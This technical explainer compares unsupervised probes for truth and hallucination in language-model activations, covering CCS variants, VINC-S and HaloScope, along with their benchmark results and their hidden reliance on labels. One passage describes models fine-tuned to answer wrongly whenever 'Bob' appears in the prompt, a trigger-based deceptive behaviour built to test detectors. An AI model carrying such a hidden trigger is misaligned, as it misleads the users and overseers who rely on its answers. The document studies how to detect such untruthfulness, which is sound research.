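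One could also start with the differences and look for the direction where $(a-b)^2$ most exceeds $a^2 + b^2$. The excess is $-2ab$, so the answer is the same eigenvector. When truth is correlated with another feature, the direction that best separates true from false activations can differ from the direction along which one would have to move an activation to turn "true" into "false". DRC is limited here because it returns a single direction for both.

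The ratio version, ratio-relative contrast (RRC), minimises the total of $(a+b)^2$ divided by the total of $a^2 + b^2$. The ratio runs from 0, when the two activations are exact opposites, to 2, when they are identical.

An example with three candidate directions shows how the objectives differ. The table gives the values for one question. The other questions have the same values, except that in each direction both signs are flipped for half of the questions, independently of the other directions, so that each half of the data averages zero.

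| Direction | $a$ | $b$ | $(a+b)^2$ | $(a-b)^2$ | $-2ab$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly opposite | 1 | −0.9 | 0.01 | 3.61 | 1.8 | 0.006 |
| Large, same sign | 3 | 1 | 16 | 4 | −6 | 1.6 |
| Tiny, equal | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0004 | 0 | −0.0002 | 2 |

Only the first direction behaves like truth. Minimising $(a+b)^2$ alone selects the tiny one, as the consistency loss tends to do. CRC-TPC maximises $(a-b)^2$ and selects the large one. DRC maximises $-2ab$ and RRC minimises the ratio, and both select the first direction.

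Variance still influences DRC. Doubling $a$ and $b$ quadruples $-2ab$, so of two equally consistent directions, DRC selects the one with more variance. RRC avoids this bias but has a worse problem with small datasets. If there are fewer pairs than numbers in an activation (4,096 for Llama-2-7b), many directions make $a + b$ exactly zero for every training pair, and they all get a perfect ratio, whatever they represent. RRC therefore needs either many pairs or activations compressed to fewer dimensions. Because RRC divides by variance, it also calls for the same caution as the birth-year probes.

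DRC is also close to an earlier variant of CCS. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) proposed contrast-consistent reflection, which looks for a plane across which each activation mirrors its partner. They reported more stable training than with CCS and similar accuracy. If we measure the mismatch by squared distance, the best plane is perpendicular to DRC's top direction.

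### Where the choice of objective matters

Schouten and Bloem compared the methods on nine datasets, reading activations at the answer and at the full stop after it. CRC-TPC usually did about as well as CCS at the answer, but it sometimes failed completely at the full stop.

| Dataset, read at the full stop | CCS, lowest / median / highest (%) | CRC-TPC (%) | DRC (%) | RRC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
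| Comparisons | 92 / 92 / 92 | 56 | 93 | 94 |
| Spanish–English translation | 99 / 99 / 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Cities | 98 / 98 / 99 | 51 | 99 | 99 |
| Amazon reviews | 92 / 93 / 93 | 53 | 93 | 93 |
| IMDB film reviews | 87 / 88 / 89 | 87 | 89 | 88 |
| EntailmentBank (science questions) | 48 / 93 / 94 | 86 | 89 | 90 |
| SNLI (inference) | 81 / 85 / 93 | 81 | 87 | 87 |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 47 / 47 / 52 | 49 | 48 | 47 |
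| RTE (inference) | 45 / 57 / 68 | 58 | 58 | 56 |

On cities, CRC-TPC scored 51%, while even the worst CCS run scored 98%. The differences still contained the information needed, since their second principal component classified the same statements with 97% accuracy. On Amazon reviews the second component reached 92%, and on comparisons the fourth reached 94%. CRC-TPC failed only because these components were not ranked first, probably because the top one had high variance for reasons unrelated to the contrast, like the second direction in the example. This qualifies the claim that the pairs alone account for the results, because a poor objective can still rank something else first even though the pairs make truth easy to find.

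DRC and RRC match the median accuracy of CCS almost exactly wherever CCS is stable. Where CCS varies between random starts, their accuracy mostly falls between its worst and best runs, and sometimes below the median. On SNLI, with activations read at the answer, CCS had a median of 86%, while DRC reached 82% and RRC 73%. Solving the eigenproblem therefore improves reproducibility more than accuracy. DRC gives the same answer every time, whereas a researcher without labels cannot use accuracy to tell a 48% run of CCS from a 94% run.

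### What the eigenvalues reveal about a dataset

An eigenproblem produces a full set of directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how strongly the two halves of the pairs oppose each other along it. If the halves differ in only one feature, one eigenvalue should be much larger than the rest (counting opposition as positive). This happens on Amazon reviews, but on COPA two eigenvalues stand out, and on SNLI the values fall off gradually. Schouten and Bloem found these flatter patterns in exactly the datasets where CCS was unreliable. CCS is probably unreliable there because its loss has several reasonable solutions, and the random initialization determines which one training reaches.

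Schouten and Bloem examined COPA more closely. Each question gives an event and two possible causes or effects, and the two texts in a pair end in "choice 1" and "choice 2". At the answer token, DRC's top direction scored 53%, about the same as guessing. To find out what the direction represented, they looked at the questions with the most extreme values. For "The host served dinner to his guests", the choice "His guests went hungry" had a value of 3.2 and "His guests were gracious" had −2.3. In a question about a woman who filed a restraining order, "The man stalked her" had 3.3 and "The man called her" had −2.5. The unpleasant option had the high value in both cases, although it is the right answer only in the second. Pairs without much emotional difference, such as a car that accelerated and a car door that opened, had values near zero.

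The top direction thus appears to track sentiment. The two choices in COPA often differ in pleasantness as well as correctness. The difference in pleasantness changes from question to question, so subtracting the average of each half cannot remove it. The second eigenvector predicted the right answer with 70% accuracy, slightly above the best of 30 CCS runs at 68%.

The sentiment interpretation is based on reading examples and was not tested separately against sentiment labels, and a 2-point margin means little on a dataset of about 500 questions. The eigenvalues still indicated that there were two candidates, but people had to read examples to interpret the first and use correct answers to confirm the second. A single dominant eigenvalue is more worrying, because it shows only that the pairs differ in one main feature, which could be something other than truth.

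### The midpoint-displacement loss

Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, had already tried to describe what CCS optimises in terms of sums and differences. They start from the shape of the sigmoid, which flattens out at both ends. If the midpoint of a pair lies far from zero, both activations fall on the same flat part and get nearly equal probabilities, even if they are far apart. CCS should therefore favour directions where pairs are widely separated and their midpoints are near zero. Their midpoint-displacement loss sets the balance with a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

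$$L_{\text{MD}} = \lambda \,\overline{(a+b)^2} - (1-\lambda)\,\overline{(a-b)^2}$$

The bars denote averages over pairs, and $w$ again has length 1. Expanding the squares connects this loss to the other methods:

$$L_{\text{MD}} = (2\lambda - 1)\,\overline{(a^2+b^2)} + \overline{2ab}$$

At $\lambda = 0$, the objective is CRC-TPC. At $\lambda = \tfrac{1}{2}$, the variance drops out, which leaves DRC. At $\lambda = 1$, the objective depends only on the sum and favors directions with low variance.

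Fry and colleagues found that the loss came closest to CCS with $\lambda$ between about 0.90 and 0.99. The resulting directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.63 with those of CCS, compared with only 0.78 between separate CCS runs. At $\lambda = 0.98$, a direction gets a negative loss only if its average $-2ab$ exceeds 96% of its average $a^2 + b^2$. Among directions that meet this condition, more variance lowers the loss further. On this account, CCS requires near-perfect consistency and uses variance to choose among the directions that have it. That fits the ablation, where consistency alone led to useless directions.

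Strictness did not raise the average score in their experiments, which covered five datasets and the activations of three models. CCS scored 71.1%, CRC-TPC 73.1%, random probes 63.9% and supervised probes 86.7%. Their loss reached 75.6% with the best $\lambda$ for each dataset, but choosing that $\lambda$ required labels. The best value was often close to 0 or 1, so much of the gain came from choosing, for each dataset, a loss similar to either CRC-TPC or CCS. The two methods' scores sometimes differed widely. On BoolQ, a set of yes-no questions, CCS scored 52% and CRC-TPC 78% with activations from UnifiedQA's encoder. On Amazon reviews with the decoder, CCS scored 94% and CRC-TPC 77%.

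The methods can also give the same answers with very different directions. On film reviews with DeBERTa, CCS scored 95.5% and CRC-TPC 95.0%, yet the cosine similarity between their directions was about 0.06. High accuracy therefore doesn't identify one direction as the model's representation of truth. Fry and colleagues conclude that CCS succeeds because of the paired data and that the exact loss isn't essential.

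A more confident probe is not necessarily more reliable. On BoolQ, the CCS probe for UnifiedQA's encoder gave more confident probabilities than the one for the decoder, but the encoder's probe was right 52% of the time and the decoder's was right 98% of the time.

### What VINC-S added

EleutherAI began its own follow-up in spring 2023, hoping to make CCS more robust. The result, VINC-S, extends CRC-TPC into a weighted sum of four terms, whose initials give it its name:

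- Variance is high when activations spread widely along the direction, like the $a^2 + b^2$ part of CRC-TPC.
- Invariance is high when paraphrases of the same statement get nearly the same value.
- Negative covariance is high when a statement and its negation get opposite values, like the $-2ab$ part.
- Supervision is high when the averages of known true and known false statements lie far apart, and a user without labels can leave it out.

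Each term has its own matrix, so the best direction is the top eigenvector of the weighted sum of these matrices. EleutherAI computes the variance and covariance terms on the average activation of each group of paraphrases. CRC-TPC is the special case with equal weights on those two terms. The method becomes DRC when only negative covariance has weight. The objective doesn't determine the sign of the direction, so EleutherAI sets it with labelled examples.

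The test was harder than the benchmarks discussed so far. It used twelve models that their developers had fine-tuned to make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer truthfully when "Alice" did. EleutherAI trained probes on easy questions with "Alice" and tested them on harder ones with "Bob". Averaged over all layers, the best settings reached an AUROC of 64.8%. A simple labelled method, the difference between the average true and average false activations, reached 63.0%, and CRC-TPC reached 61.1%. Paraphrase invariance helped only slightly, if at all. EleutherAI described the empirical side of the project as "largely unsuccessful" because no method generalised predictably better than the others.

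In EleutherAI's experiments, the best settings all included the variance term and left out negative covariance. Including negative covariance lowered the scores averaged over layers. This conflicts with the case for DRC, and EleutherAI had expected the reverse because variance seemed unprincipled. Schouten and Bloem keep the covariance, discard the variance, and get good results. Differences between the experiments may explain the conflict. Schouten and Bloem measured accuracy at one middle layer, on the kind of data they had fitted, while EleutherAI measured transfer to contexts with systematic errors and averaged over layers that may contain little about truth. At the layer EleutherAI's heuristic would choose, nearly every setting with a variance term worked well. The effects were also small, and the activations used for training came from the answer token, where the fine-tuning had not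 prepared the models to be read. EleutherAI's result is a reason to doubt that DRC transfers better than CRC-TPC, but not a strong reason to prefer CRC-TPC on ordinary data.

### Choosing an objective and a solver

For someone starting now, DRC is the most sensible default. It takes about as much compute as CRC-TPC, avoids that method's failures at the full stop and needs no random restarts, and its eigenvalues can reveal a badly constructed dataset. CRC-TPC is worth running alongside it. If their results differ, selecting for variance and selecting for consistency lead to different features, and reading the examples at the extremes of each direction, as in the COPA case, is an easy way to identify them. CCS is mainly useful for comparison with earlier work.

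A better solver won't help when the pairs differ more strongly in some other feature than in truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested CCS and the top component of the pair differences on political statements, using Llama 3.1 8B. Even when the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, both methods' answers matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy.

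CCS also did worse than a newer unsupervised method in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025). Even with the best layer and the better sign, which both require labels to identify, CCS reached 67% on maths problems and 63% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The newer method reached 77% and 91%. It searches for a set of true and false labels that the model can easily predict from one another, rather than for a direction.

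## How to run HaloScope

HaloScope works without contrast pairs. It starts from a model's answers to open-ended questions, one answer per question, and ends with a classifier that estimates whether a new answer is correct. Du and colleagues have in mind services such as chatbots, which produce large numbers of answers that nobody has checked. They treat such a pool as a mixture of two kinds of question-answer pairs:

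$$\mathbb{P}_{\text{unlabelled}} = (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{P}_{\text{true}} + \pi\,\mathbb{P}_{\text{hal}}$$

Here $\mathbb{P}_{\text{true}}$ is the distribution of truthful pairs, $\mathbb{P}_{\text{hal}}$ is the distribution of hallucinated pairs, and $\pi$ is the mixing ratio. If $\pi = 0.2$, each answer in the pool has a one in five chance of being a hallucination. Statisticians call this mixture Huber's contamination model and use it for data with an unknown share of bad measurements.

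### Collecting answers and activations

The prompt is "Answer the question concisely", followed by the question. For questions about a passage, the passage comes first. Du and colleagues generate each answer with a five-beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial answers at each step and returns the most probable complete one. Picking tokens partly at random worked almost as well in their tests.

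HaloScope then runs the model on the question and answer together and saves the activation at the last token, using the same layer for every answer. The saved activation is the output of the whole layer for LLaMA models and the output of the layer's feedforward part for OPT models. The feedforward part processes each token separately after the attention part has combined information from different tokens. With $N$ answers and $d$ numbers per activation, the result is a table $F$ with $N$ rows and $d$ columns.

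### Computing the membership score

The next step is to subtract the pool's average activation from every row. CCS needs a separate average for each half of its contrast pairs, but here there is only one group. A singular value decomposition then factorises the centred table:

$$F = U\Sigma V^\top$$

The columns of $V$ are the singular vectors $v_1, v_2, \dots$, ordered from most variation to least. The diagonal of $\Sigma$ holds the singular values $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$. HaloScope doesn't use $U$.

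The simplest membership score uses only the first vector. If $f_i$ is the centred activation of answer $i$, the score is the squared length of its projection on $v_1$:

$$\zeta_i = \langle f_i, v_1 \rangle^2$$

The full version averages over the top $k$ vectors and weights each one by its singular value:

$$\zeta_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \sigma_j \,\langle f_i, v_j \rangle^2$$

The weights make the score depend heavily on the first few vectors. Over the whole pool, the squared projections on $v_j$ add up to $\sigma_j^2$, and weighting them by $\sigma_j$ makes the total $\sigma_j^3$. If $\sigma_1$ is twice $\sigma_2$, the first vector contributes eight times as much as the second, compared with four times without weights.

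Squaring removes the sign, so HaloScope, unlike CCS, ignores which side of the centre an answer lies on. It assumes that answers far from the centre are hallucinated. If this assumption is wrong for a pool of answers, the guesses come out reversed, so some later users check it with labels. For example, *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping* (2026) used HaloScope as a baseline and chose the sign of the score on a validation set.

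### Why hallucinated answers should score high

In slides for NeurIPS 2024, Du and colleagues explain the assumption geometrically. If most answers are truthful and have similar activations, the average activation is close to theirs, so centring places them near the origin and the few hallucinated answers farther away. The first singular vector maximises the sum of squared projections, which gives large distances the most weight, so it points towards the hallucinations.

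Suppose each of a model's activations has only two numbers and the pool contains five answers. Answers A to D are truthful, and E is hallucinated.

| Answer | Activation | Centred | Projection on $v_1$ | Score, $k=1$ | Score, $k=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 0) | (−1, −3) | −2.83 | 8 | 30.0 |
| B | (6, 2) | (1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| C | (2, 4) | (−3, 1) | −1.41 | 2 | 20.5 |
| D | (4, 2) | (−1, −1) | −1.41 | 2 | 6.6 |
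| E | (9, 7) | (4, 4) | 5.66 | 32 | 106.1 |

The average activation is (5, 3), and subtracting it gives the third column. The centred points vary most along the rising diagonal, so $v_1 = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. A point's projection on $v_1$ is the sum of its two centred coordinates divided by $\sqrt{2}$. For E this is $8/\sqrt{2} \approx 5.66$, and its square is 32. With $k = 1$ and a threshold of 10, only E is above the threshold, so all five guesses are right. With a threshold of 5, A would also count as hallucinated, although it is truthful and lies on the opposite side of the centre from E.

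The last column adds the falling diagonal as a second vector. The squared projections add up to 44 on the first vector and 12 on the second, so the weights are $\sqrt{44} \approx 6.6$ and $\sqrt{12} \approx 3.5$. A and C are equally far from the centre, but A scores higher because it lies mostly along $v_1$.

If E were the only correct answer and A to D were hallucinated, the scores would be the same and all five guesses would be wrong. *Geometric Uncertainty for Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports a similar reversal in real data. When sampled answers were placed in an embedding space, hallucinations lay nearer the edge if they made up less than half of the answers, and nearer the middle if they made up more than three-quarters.

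The score comes from earlier work on image recognition. *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for finding images of unfamiliar kinds in an unlabelled collection. For each image, the method computes a gradient, which describes how the classifier's error would change with each of its weights, and squares the gradient's projection on the top singular vector. The paper gives a guarantee for this method, which Du (2025) also sets out in *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning*. Under certain assumptions, with enough data and a large enough model, the average projection of the unfamiliar images stays above a positive constant divided by $\pi$, while that of the ordinary images stays close to zero.

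The guarantee doesn't apply to HaloScope, because the image method measures every gradient from the average of a clean, labelled set of ordinary images. HaloScope has no clean set of truthful answers, so it measures from the average of the whole mixture, which the hallucinations shift. In the example, the truthful answers alone have an average of (4, 2), which is where D lies. Yet D scores 2 and B scores 0, because E shifts the mixture's average towards itself. Du proves no corresponding result for HaloScope, so the evidence that hallucinated answers score higher is empirical. Du and colleagues report "a reasonable separation" in a plot of the scores from layer 14 of LLaMA-2-7b on TyDiQA-GP, a set of questions about passages.

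### Splitting the pool and training the classifier

Answers with a membership score above a threshold $T$ form the guessed hallucinated group $\hat{H}$, and the rest form the guessed truthful group $\hat{R}$. Setting $T$ means guessing the mixing ratio. For example, a threshold at the 80th percentile of the scores marks a fifth of the pool as hallucinated. Du and colleagues choose $T$, $k$ and the layer using 100 labelled question-answer pairs, so the method still needs some labels.

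The classifier is a small neural network with two layers. It turns an activation into 1,024 intermediate values, sets the negative ones to zero and combines the rest into a single number $g(x)$, which should be positive for truthful answers. Ideally, training would minimise the error rate in each group:

$$R(g) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \hat{R}}\big[\mathbb{1}\{g(x) \le 0\}\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x \in \hat{H}}\big[\mathbb{1}\{g(x) > 0\}\big]$$

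The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. The first term is the share of the guessed truthful group that the classifier labels hallucinated, and the second is the share of the guessed hallucinated group that it labels truthful. Each term is averaged over its own group, so the two groups count equally whatever their sizes. Gradient-based training cannot minimise a count of errors directly, because small changes to the weights usually leave the count unchanged. Du and colleagues therefore replace the count with a smooth approximation based on the sigmoid function.

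HaloScope trains the network for 50 passes over the pool by stochastic gradient descent, with batches of 512 answers and a learning rate that starts at 0.05 and falls over time. The TruthfulQA pool contains 512 answers, so each pass is a single update and the whole run has only 50 updates.

To judge a new answer, the researcher runs the model on the question and answer, reads the activation at the same place and computes

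$$S(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g(x)}}.$$

A value near 1 means the answer is probably truthful, whereas a high membership score meant it was probably untruthful. HaloScope no longer needs the singular vectors at this stage. It needs only the answer in question, so it takes much less compute to run than detectors that generate ten answers to every question and compare them.

### The 2024 experiments

Du and colleagues tested HaloScope on LLaMA-2-chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and OPT models with 6.7 and 13 billion. They used four question-answering datasets. The model sees only the question in TruthfulQA and TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, but also sees a passage containing the answer in CoQA (conversational questions) and TyDiQA-GP. Du and colleagues reserved a quarter of each dataset for testing and 100 questions for validation, and used the model's answers to the rest as the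 unlabelled pool.

An answer counted as truthful if its BLEURT score against the reference answer was above 0.5. BLEURT is a trained model that rates how similar two texts are, so it measures correctness only indirectly.

For each dataset, the table compares HaloScope with the best of eight other detectors, excluding CCS. Some of these detectors measure how improbable the answer's tokens were, some measure how well ten sampled answers agree, and some ask the model how confident it is.

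| Dataset | Questions | LLaMA-2-7b: HaloScope (AUROC, %) | LLaMA-2-7b: best other | OPT-6.7b: HaloScope | OPT-6.7b: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 78.64 | 62.17 | 73.17 | 59.13 |
| TriviaQA | 9,960 | 77.40 | 75.96 | 72.36 | 71.49 |
| CoQA | 7,983 | 76.42 | 74.70 | 77.64 | 71.23 |
| TyDiQA-GP | 3,696 | 94.04 | 78.45 | 80.98 | 75.28 |

HaloScope comes first in every case, by 14 to 16 points on TruthfulQA but by less than 2 on TriviaQA. On TriviaQA, the strongest rival for LLaMA-2-7b measures how much the wording of ten sampled answers overlaps. HaloScope's practical advantage there is that it doesn't need to generate the extra answers. The comparison slightly favors the rivals, because it uses the best one in each case and no single rival was best throughout.

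On TruthfulQA, HaloScope came within 2.4 points of the supervised ceiling of 81.04% AUROC, but the test set has only about 200 questions. By a standard approximation, an AUROC near 79% has a sampling error of roughly 3 points on a set of that size, so the true gap could be noticeably larger or smaller. The ceiling may also be an underestimate, since it is based on only 512 labelled examples.

HaloScope also worked on the larger models. With LLaMA-2-13b it reached 80.37% on TruthfulQA and 95.68% on TyDiQA-GP, slightly more than with the 7B model. With OPT-13b it reached 82.41% on TruthfulQA, 9 points more than with OPT-6.7b, but on TyDiQA-GP the difference between the two OPT models was less than a point, again in favor of the larger one.

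Other checks on LLaMA-2-7b gave similar results. A different random split of the data gave 76.39% on TruthfulQA and about 95% on TyDiQA-GP. Marking answers with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap in wording, gave 74.16% and 91.53%. HaloScope also reached 79.37% on sentences from biographical articles written by a language model, and 75.84% on the model's summaries of documents. On both tasks, it beat the three other methods tested.

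HaloScope nearly matched supervised training in 2024, but later results show that this doesn't hold for every dataset and model. *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (Park, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared HaloScope with a classifier trained on fully labelled data, using newer models. With LLaMA-3.1-8b, HaloScope scored 70.6% on TruthfulQA and 76.2% on TriviaQA, about 7.5 points below the labelled classifier on each. It came within about a point of the classifier on SciQ, a set of science questions, and NQ Open, which uses questions people typed into a search engine. With Qwen-2.5-7b, the gap ranged from 0.4 points on TruthfulQA to 8.6 on TriviaQA.

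HaloScope did much worse in OpenHalDet, Li and colleagues' benchmark. Its average AUROC over the question-answering datasets was between 57% and 61% for four Llama and Qwen models, while a labelled classifier averaged between 74% and 81%. Two of HaloScope's three authors also worked on this benchmark, so unfamiliarity with the method is unlikely to explain the drop. But the benchmark version averages activations over the answer's tokens, uses logistic regression instead of the two-layer network, and uses GPT-4o-mini to mark the answers. Any of these changes could have lowered the scores, so the result mainly shows that HaloScope's performance can depend on how it is set up.

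### Which parts of the method matter

Du and colleagues varied one part of the method at a time. The table gives AUROC in percent for several of these variants.

| Version | LLaMA-2-7b, TruthfulQA | LLaMA-2-7b, TyDiQA-GP | OPT-6.7b, TruthfulQA | OPT-6.7b, TyDiQA-GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 78.64 | 94.04 | 73.17 | 80.98 |
| No singular-value weights | 77.24 | 90.26 | 71.72 | 80.18 |
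| Scores summed over layers | 65.82 | 87.62 | 62.98 | 70.03 |
| Activations from layer output | 78.64 | 94.04 | 68.95 | 75.72 |
| Activations from attention output | 75.63 | 92.85 | 69.84 | 73.47 |
| Activations from feedforward output | 76.06 | 93.33 | 73.17 | 80.98 |

The choice of layer matters most. For LLaMA-2-7b, AUROC on TruthfulQA rose with depth until about layers 8 to 14 and then fell. Summing scores across layers lowered AUROC by 6 to 13 points, probably because the early and late layers separate truthful from hallucinated answers poorly and so add mostly noise.

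OPT's scores depend more than LLaMA's on where within a layer the activation is read. On TyDiQA-GP, OPT scored about 5 points higher with the feedforward output than with the layer output. Du and colleagues appear to have chosen the location by comparing scores on the test questions, since the best scores in that comparison are identical to the main results. If so, the main results for OPT are somewhat too high.

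Removing the singular-value weights lowered the AUROC in all four cases. Three of the drops are under 1.5 points, and only the 3.8-point drop on TyDiQA-GP with LLaMA-2-7b is clearly more than noise. When the number of vectors, $k$, was varied from 1 to 10 on TruthfulQA, a moderate number worked best. The HaloScope paper concludes that hallucinated answers differ from truthful ones along a few directions rather than one. In the earlier image method, using several vectors made little difference.

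The size of the pool had a less regular effect.

| Unlabelled answers | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC on TruthfulQA (%) | 73.34 | 76.09 | 75.61 | 73.00 | 75.50 | 78.64 |

Du and colleagues interpret this as a slight decline with less data and recommend a large pool. But 400 answers did no better than 100, and the last 12 answers apparently added 3 points, which seems too large a gain from so few answers. The result probably varies by a few points depending on which answers happen to be in the pool, with the headline figure of 78.64% near the top of that range. The more useful finding is that 100 unlabelled answers were enough to reach 73%, well above the best of the eight other detectors.

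The last ablation removes the classifier and uses the membership score itself to judge test answers. This gave a lower AUROC on all four datasets with LLaMA-2-7b. It isn't obvious why a classifier trained on the score's guesses should beat the score. The usual explanation for learning from noisy labels is that random errors average out. Suppose that a truthful answer gets the wrong label with probability $a$ and a hallucinated one with probability $b$. If $p(x)$ is the chance that an answer with activation $x$ is really hallucinated, the chance that it carries the label "hallucinated" is

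$$a + (1 - a - b)\,p(x).$$

As long as $a + b$ is less than 1, this rises with $p(x)$, so a classifier that learns to predict the noisy labels still ranks the answers correctly.

HaloScope's labelling errors are not random, because its guessed labels are a fixed function of the same activation that the classifier reads. A classifier that learned this function exactly would only reproduce the threshold rule, so any improvement over that rule must come from learning it inexactly. A lightly trained network probably learns the broad difference between the two groups but not the exact boundary. It can also use directions outside the top $k$ and treat the two sides of the centre differently. If this explanation is right, longer training or a larger network could make HaloScope worse.

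The membership score still accounts for most of HaloScope's advantage. Du and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier on labels guessed from other scores, including semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of sampled answers varies. Training raised semantic entropy's AUROC from 62.17% to 65.98% on TruthfulQA and from 73.89% to 77.06% on TyDiQA-GP. A second score, based on whether sampled answers contradict the main one, gained about 4 points on each dataset. HaloScope was almost 13 points ahead of the trained version of semantic entropy on TruthfulQA and 17 ahead on TyDiQA-GP.

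### Moving to new questions

Du and colleagues also tested whether HaloScope transfers between datasets. They computed the singular vectors from TriviaQA answers, used them to score unlabelled answers to TruthfulQA questions, and trained a classifier on the resulting guesses. The classifier reached 76.26% on TruthfulQA, compared with 78.64% when the vectors came from TruthfulQA itself.

Only the vectors transfer in this test, because the classifier learns from the target dataset's own unlabelled answers. The result suggests that the directions along which TriviaQA answers vary most are also useful for sorting TruthfulQA answers. It doesn't show that a classifier trained on TriviaQA would work on TruthfulQA. Transferring the classifier would be the relevant test for a service whose users start asking about new topics before it has collected unlabelled answers on them.

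Du and colleagues acknowledge that HaloScope works less well when the test data differ drastically from the unlabelled pool. They suggest training the classifier to be robust to such shifts, but leave this to future work. Until then, the safest course is to collect new answers and repeat the whole procedure when the questions change. New answers are easy to collect, but checking that the threshold and the layer still suit them requires new labels.

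## Labels and class balance that each method still relies on

CCS and HaloScope both train their classifiers without labels, but the original experiments used correct answers to prepare data, choose settings and score results. Both methods also depend on the balance of right and wrong answers in their training data, which is hard to check without labels. The table lists where the experiments used correct answers.

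| Method | Use of correct answers | Labels used | Possible alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | Balancing the questions | One per question | Random answer order or random negation |
| CCS | Putting one right answer in each multiple-choice pair | One per question | Yes-no questions |
| CCS | Choosing the sign | The test labels | Conjunctions |
| HaloScope | Choosing the layer, $k$ and $T$ | 100 per dataset | Settings from another dataset |
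| HaloScope | Choosing where to read OPT's activations | Apparently the test labels | The 100 validation labels |

### Labels in the CCS experiments

Burns and colleagues balanced every dataset so that each answer was right for half of the questions, which requires knowing the answers. Their zero-shot baseline also benefited from this, because they calibrated it to choose each answer equally often. If "Yes" were right for 90% of the questions, that calibration would cap the baseline's accuracy at 60%. The comparison between CCS and the baseline is therefore fair, but it covers only balanced data, which suits both methods.

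Logic guarantees that exactly one member of each pair is right for yes-no questions, but questions with more than two possible answers need labels to ensure this. Two topics picked at random would include the right one only half the time for AG News, which has four topics, and one time in seven for DBpedia-14, another of the datasets, which has 14. In all the other pairs both texts would be false, and the CCS loss would still push the probe to score one of them as true. Asking a separate yes-no question about each topic would avoid this, but "Yes" would be right for only 7% of the DBpedia questions, which creates a balance problem.

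The third use of labels is to choose each probe's sign. Burns and colleagues score each probe with whichever sign gives the higher test accuracy. This choice requires very few labels. For a probe with 71% accuracy, the average for CCS, one labelled question gives the correct sign 71% of the time, and a majority vote over 21 gives it 98% of the time, assuming independent errors.

A bigger concern is that the sign is chosen separately for each test set. Suppose a probe trained on film reviews put true answers on the positive side for film reviews but on the negative side for questions about news. If the same scoring rule applied in the transfer tests, the probe would get full credit on both, but anyone who had fixed the sign on film reviews would get most of the news questions wrong. High transfer accuracy therefore shows that a direction still separates the answers on a new task, but not that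 the true side stays the same.

Later work has mostly kept this convention. Canavan and colleagues (2026) choose whichever sign gives the better AUROC for their fully unsupervised probes. They also use labels to choose the layer, based on how well CCS does on a standard version of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

### Labels in the HaloScope experiments

Du and colleagues use 100 labelled validation answers per dataset to choose the layer, the number of singular vectors $k$ and the threshold $T$. The unlabelled pool has 7,370 answers for TriviaQA, about 74 per label, and 512 for TruthfulQA, about five per label.

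The other detectors mostly ran with the default settings from their own papers, so they did not benefit from these labels. This gives HaloScope some advantage, but probably not enough to explain its lead on TruthfulQA. Du and colleagues also trained a classifier on guesses from semantic entropy and tuned it on the same validation answers, and it still scored almost 13 points lower than HaloScope.

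The HaloScope paper compares the method with a classifier trained on a fully labelled pool, but not with a probe trained directly on the 100 labelled answers. The second comparison would be more informative because it would help show how much of HaloScope's performance comes from the unlabelled data. If the probe did nearly as well as HaloScope, the unlabelled data would be adding little.

One hundred answers is also a small sample for choosing between many combinations of settings. By a standard approximation, an AUROC near 79% has a sampling error of 4 to 5 points on a balanced set of that size, so the best combination on the validation set may rank first partly by chance. This makes the choice of settings less reliable and could lower the reported scores somewhat, but it doesn't inflate them, because the test questions are separate.

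Du and colleagues appear to have chosen where to read OPT-6.7b's activations based on test scores. If they had read them from the layer output, as they did for LLaMA, HaloScope would still have beaten the best of the eight other detectors by almost 10 points on TruthfulQA, but by only 0.4 points on TyDiQA-GP. HaloScope's apparent lead on TyDiQA-GP with OPT therefore depends almost entirely on this choice.

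HaloScope also depends on the sign of its membership score, which is useful only if hallucinated answers score higher than truthful ones. The paper assumes they do and describes no check against labels. Tuning on labelled answers gives some indirect protection, since a layer where the score had the wrong sign would probably do badly on the validation set and not be chosen. The released code may also try both signs, though the paper doesn't mention it, so anyone reusing the code should check this before calling the sign label-free.

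*Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping* used the same validation labels to set the sign and to choose the threshold percentile, the singular vectors and the final version of the classifier. Some later benchmarks go further and fit HaloScope with labels.

### Fixing the sign with conjunctions

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues describe a way to find the sign of a CCS probe without labels, though they didn't use it in their experiments. The method relies on the predictable effect that joining two statements with "and" or "or" has on truth.

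Suppose the probe puts "Cats are mammals" in group A and "Spiders have six legs" in group B. If this split correctly separates true from false, exactly one of the statements is true. "Cats are mammals and spiders have six legs" must then be false, and "Cats are mammals or spiders have six legs" must be true. The researcher doesn't need to know which of the original statements is true. If the probe then puts the "and" statement in group B and the "or" statement in group A, B is the false group.

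A single pair of statements could mislead, because the probe makes mistakes. Suppose half of the statements are true, the probe is right about 71% of them and its errors are independent. Two statements that it puts in different groups then differ in truth only 59% of the time. The "and" statement that joins them is false 79% of the time, because it is also false when both parts are false. If the probe is right about 71% of the compound statements too, it puts about 62% of the "and" statements in the false group. Each compound statement is a weaker signal than a labelled question, but compound statements take only computing time, and a few hundred would almost certainly settle the sign.

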